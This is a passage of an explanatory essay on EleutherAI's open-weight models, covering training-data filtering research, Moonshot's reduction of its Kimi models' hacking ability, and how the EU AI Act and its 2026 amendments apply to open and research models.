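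Some of Biderman's Senate testimony fits the new approach well. If company filters only cover up a deeper problem, it makes sense to remove the problem from the training data. The study also supports the claim that open research contributes to safety. Some companies had mentioned filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said exactly what they removed or how they measured the effect. The argument about context is harder to reconcile with filtering, because a developer who removes this kind of biology from the training data makes that choice for every later user, including vaccine researchers.

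### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

EleutherAI's safety argument is strongest for models like its own. Pythia gave researchers unusually good material and was much weaker than the best models of its time, so it probably added little danger. Releasing only the weights of a frontier model offers less to researchers, few of whom can run it, and a mistake would have worse consequences. *Deep Ignorance* does not show that filtering training data would make the case for releasing a frontier model as strong. Its models handled only text, had not been trained to follow instructions and were less capable than other open models of similar size.

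The Chinese company Moonshot has since tried to remove a dangerous ability from a model near the frontier. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It was well behind the leading US models but better than any earlier open-weight model, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, as The Decoder reported.

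For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot cut material related to cyberattacks. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), it did so both in the training text and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

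| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released version still solved four tasks in five, more than twice as many as K3.

This differed from EleutherAI's experiment. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. It therefore probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking at the start. Hacking was also less suitable for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking depends heavily on ordinary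 programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Therefore, neither the Kimi scores nor filtering's success in a model with 6.9 billion parameters shows whether it would work for a frontier model trained from scratch on data without dangerous biology. The scores also do not show how easily further training could restore the abilities that Moonshot removed.

Moonshot defended releasing K3.1 Pro with an argument close to marginal risk. According to InternetUA, it said that it did not want to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capabilities, and that open models can help organisations improve their own security. By that standard K3.1 Pro added little, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher and Moonshot ranked the best closed models above its own. But the score of Moonshot's open models had risen from 33.3% to 81% in about three months, which would not show up if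 each release were compared only with its current rivals.

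## What did the final law give them, and how does it treat EleutherAI's models?

The final AI Act exempts most open models from the duties that EleutherAI and its allies had called unworkable. Under the Commission's current guidance, EleutherAI's own models probably have no duties as general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament approved the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) on 13 March 2024, eight months after the coalition made its five recommendations.

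| July 2023 request | Final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Recital 103 describes open-source AI components as software and data, including models, tools, services and processes. The binding articles contain no definition. | Partly met |
| Keep free development and uploading outside the Act | Article 2(12) exempts many open-source AI systems, and Article 53(2) waives some duties for open models. Under Recital 103, uploading to a repository is not in itself monetisation. | Partly met |
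| Keep the AI Office and involve open-source developers | The Act gives an AI Office inside the Commission a central role and creates an advisory forum for outside groups. | Largely met |
| Allow limited real-world testing under the research exemption | Article 2(8) leaves real-world testing outside the exemption. | Refused |
| Replace the single set of duties with two tiers | Article 53 sets basic duties for general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds more for those with systemic risk. | Met, but with a different dividing line |

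The French, German and Italian governments and companies such as Mistral also pressed for lighter rules on foundation models in the last months of the negotiations, so EleutherAI did not necessarily cause the parts of the final text that match its requests.

### Which duties does an open model escape?

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose models:

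- write technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to authorities on request
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build it into their systems
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

Providers of open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for other companies. To qualify, they must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Article 54(6) also frees them from appointing a representative in the EU, an expense that a US group like EleutherAI would otherwise face.

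Providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The reason given in Recital 104 is that releasing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether its developer respected copyright. EleutherAI could write the summary easily, since it publishes and documents its data. The copyright policy is harder because providers must identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining, and openness does not help with that.

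This relief does not apply to open models with systemic risk. Their providers have all four duties, and under Article 55 they must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

Article 53 does not require a quality management system, an entry in a public database or a ten-year archive, all of which the coalition had objected to in Parliament's draft. The technical documentation must still cover energy use, but providers of ordinary open models do not have to write that documentation.

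The Act is in some ways more lenient than the coalition's plan. Article 53 does not require ordinary open models to meet the rules on risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and safeguards against illegal output that EleutherAI and its allies had accepted for models in service. The Act is stricter on free uploads. The coalition wanted no duties for them, but Article 53 applies to any free release that counts as placing the model on the market.

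The documentation waiver is somewhat at odds with the coalition's case for openness. The coalition had argued that successful open projects document their work anyway. If so, the duty would have added little work for them. The waiver helps a company that publishes weights with a sparse model card more than it helps EleutherAI.

Open general-purpose models also lack an exemption that other open components have. A company that builds a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, must make a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help it needs from them. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how such an agreement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its makers.

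### Does publishing a research model trigger the duties?

Three exemptions in *Article 2* could help a research group, but none clearly covers uploading weights:

- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that somebody develops and puts into service solely for scientific research.
- Article 2(8) exempts research and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.
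- Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, involve banned practices or fall under the transparency rules of Article 50.

Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that publication can end a researcher's protection. Article 2(6) mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market, and Article 2(8) stops applying once the model is on the market. Article 2(12) covers systems, which combine a model with other parts such as a user interface, so it does not clearly help someone who publishes only weights. Two days after the political deal, the law professor Hacker (2023) praised the research exemption in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* but found it unclear how it applied to models that academics publish in open repositories.

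How the Act treats EleutherAI's models depends largely on whether a free upload is a "commercial activity". Under the Commission's handbook on EU product law, the relevant factors are how regularly somebody supplies a product, what kind of organisation they are and what they intend. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count as commercial, but a non-profit can still act commercially. EleutherAI sells nothing, which favours treating its uploads as non-commercial, but it has full-time contributors and releases models regularly, so it is not an occasional supplier.

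Wernick and Meding favour a broad reading of "commercial" that includes professional activity. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as product safety, and that it covers public bodies, which rarely trade. These are good reasons to cover an authority that builds a system for deciding on benefits, but weaker reasons to cover a group that uploads weights for other scientists. Recital 109 also supports EleutherAI, since it excludes people who develop or use models for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models. But recitals are not binding, and no court has settled the question.

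Wernick and Meding think enforcement against research organisations is unlikely. They worry more that cautious legal departments will tell researchers not to publish. Based on experience with the EU's data protection law, they put the chance that the Act will influence research above 50%. The International Conference on Machine Learning, which accepted the Pythia paper in 2023, already requires authors to comply with the Act.

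The coalition clearly lost on real-world testing, but the restriction probably has little effect on EleutherAI. Wernick and Meding interpret it as applying to high-risk systems, and a general demo of a language model is not usually one. A free demo of an open model could also qualify for the open-source exemption in Article 2(12), though it would still have to be clear to users of a chatbot that they are dealing with AI.

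### Are EleutherAI's models general-purpose AI models?

All of this matters only if a model counts as general-purpose. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its broad abilities and its training on a large amount of data, and sets no minimum computing power. Recital 98 suggests a low bar, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general enough. GPT-NeoX-20B and the larger Pythia models would meet it.

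The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a higher bar, using 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an indicator that a model which generates language is a general-purpose model. They were published two weeks before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but they are the best available guide to how the Commission will apply the law.

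A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Pythia-12B has about 12 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (12 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The table applies the same formula to other models, including Comma v0.1, which EleutherAI and partner institutions trained in 2025 on public-domain and openly licensed text.

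| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | 22% |
| *Deep Ignorance* models, each | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 23% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10^22 | 57% |
| Comma v0.1, longer run | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 84% |

All four models are below the indicator and at less than a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. Even the 16 Pythia models together took only about 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is still below the indicator. But the margin is shrinking, and EleutherAI could pass the indicator by training a model of Comma's size on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

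If Pythia, GPT-NeoX-20B or Comma did count, EleutherAI would have until 2 August 2027 to comply, because that deadline applies to providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The *Deep Ignorance* models came out a few days after that cutoff, so the 2027 deadline doesn't apply to them.

The guidelines also largely resolve the complaint about checkpoints. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the developer's later work on it as part of the same model, so Pythia's 2,464 checkpoints would belong to 16 models at most. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, not every modification creates a new model, so people who fine-tune someone else's model do not automatically take on all of a provider's duties. In 2023, EleutherAI had complained that Parliament's draft treated hobbyists who did this the same way as OpenAI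 and Google.

For models above the indicator, the waiver depends on the licence. Wernick and Meding explain that the guidelines let developers reasonably restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A licence that allows only research would disqualify the model, but the same restriction could help research groups argue that they are not supplying a commercial product. Pythia's licence allows commercial use, so EleutherAI would keep the waiver if the models ever needed it.

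Developers can also lose the waiver by charging money. Under Recital 103, the open-source exceptions do not cover components that developers sell or otherwise monetise, for example through paid technical support. Donations and grants do not obviously count as monetisation, since the donors are not paying for access to the model.

### What changed in 2026?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A week earlier, the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, came into force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It leaves the research exemptions, the exemption for open-source systems and Article 53 unchanged.

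The Omnibus also affects open models by rewriting Article 25(4), which covers agreements between suppliers and makers of high-risk systems, and by adding breaches of it to the offences that can lead to fines. Open general-purpose models are still not exempt from that article. Models below the 10^23 indicator probably are, because the exemption covers open-source components other than general-purpose models.

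The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and open-source systems are not exempt. It covers systems meant to produce such material, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce it without significant technical modification. This concerns makers of open image generators much more than EleutherAI, whose best-known models produce text. Recital 12 mentions data cleaning as one possible safeguard, which is similar to the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. Lawmakers thus acknowledged that a developer can do less about an open release than about a system on its own servers.

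The Omnibus gave researchers little of the clarity they had hoped for on publication. Wernick and Meding note that the Commission's original proposal recognised the need for guidelines on the research exemptions, mainly because of medical AI. The adopted regulation does not require the Commission to write them.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) provides some early evidence of how developers are responding to the Act. The study searched Hugging Face, where EleutherAI publishes its models, and collected about 4.2 million repository cards (the information pages for models, datasets and demo applications), a million discussions and more than 70 million descriptions of changes. The data ran to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission's power to fine began. Two people independently classified every possible mention of the Act and agreed in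 96% of cases.

After removing false matches, many of them caused by the language code for Arosi, the team had 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 change descriptions. Only 0.033% of cards mentioned the Act. Of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned it, 94% contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility, often without explaining how the developer complied. Nine cards claimed that the Act did not apply, and one of these wrongly described 10^23 FLOP as a threshold in the Act itself.

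Most of the three million models on the site are probably too small to have duties under Article 53, and a developer can publish a training summary without naming the Act, so the low share does not show that developers are ignoring the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers rely on the open-source waiver, but warn that uploading a model to Hugging Face is not enough to qualify for it. They cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence.

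The study also includes an example of the effect EleutherAI feared. In one discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two open image generators, said they had retired both models partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. They also wanted to tidy up their range of models, so the law may not have been decisive.

EleutherAI may have little to put in the account of compliance costs that it promised in 2023. If its models remain below the indicator, it won't have to produce the training summary or copyright policy that Article 53 requires. Its main expense would be legal advice on whether the Act applies. Reporting that expense would still help lawmakers, because small groups have to answer the same question even if they turn out to have no duties.

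### Should the rules for open models be stricter?

Hacker thought the deal of December 2023 was too lenient. The basic duties covered little beyond transparency and copyright, and Hacker wanted every foundation model to meet standards for cybersecurity, safety testing and the prevention of illegal output. Hacker argued that fixing a fault once in the model is cheaper than fixing it a thousand times in the products built on it. Hacker also understood the deal as exempting open models from all the basic duties. The final text is slightly stricter because it kept the copyright policy and the training summary for open models.

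Hacker proposed minimum standards for open models starting at 10^24 FLOP and a ban on releasing the weights of "quite highly-performing" models, at around 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to offer these models through an online service, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and might use the model for malware or biological or chemical terrorism.

The minimum standards would not affect any of the EleutherAI models above. Hacker cited an estimate that compliance would add about 1% to development costs for models of around 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is a reasonable answer to companies such as Mistral, but it is of little use for judging the costs to a non-profit that trains much smaller models on donated computers, since the cost of legal work does not fall in proportion to the size of the model.

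The ban is harder to defend. It would have left Comma legal by a narrow margin but stopped EleutherAI from publishing the weights of much larger models, ruling out research at that scale like its work with Pythia's checkpoints. Hacker's short statement also does not compare the danger of such models with what people could already do using other tools, a comparison Kapoor and colleagues later asked for. Compute is also a poor measure of the danger that worried Hacker most. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* used the same amount of training compute but differed greatly in their knowledge of biological threats.
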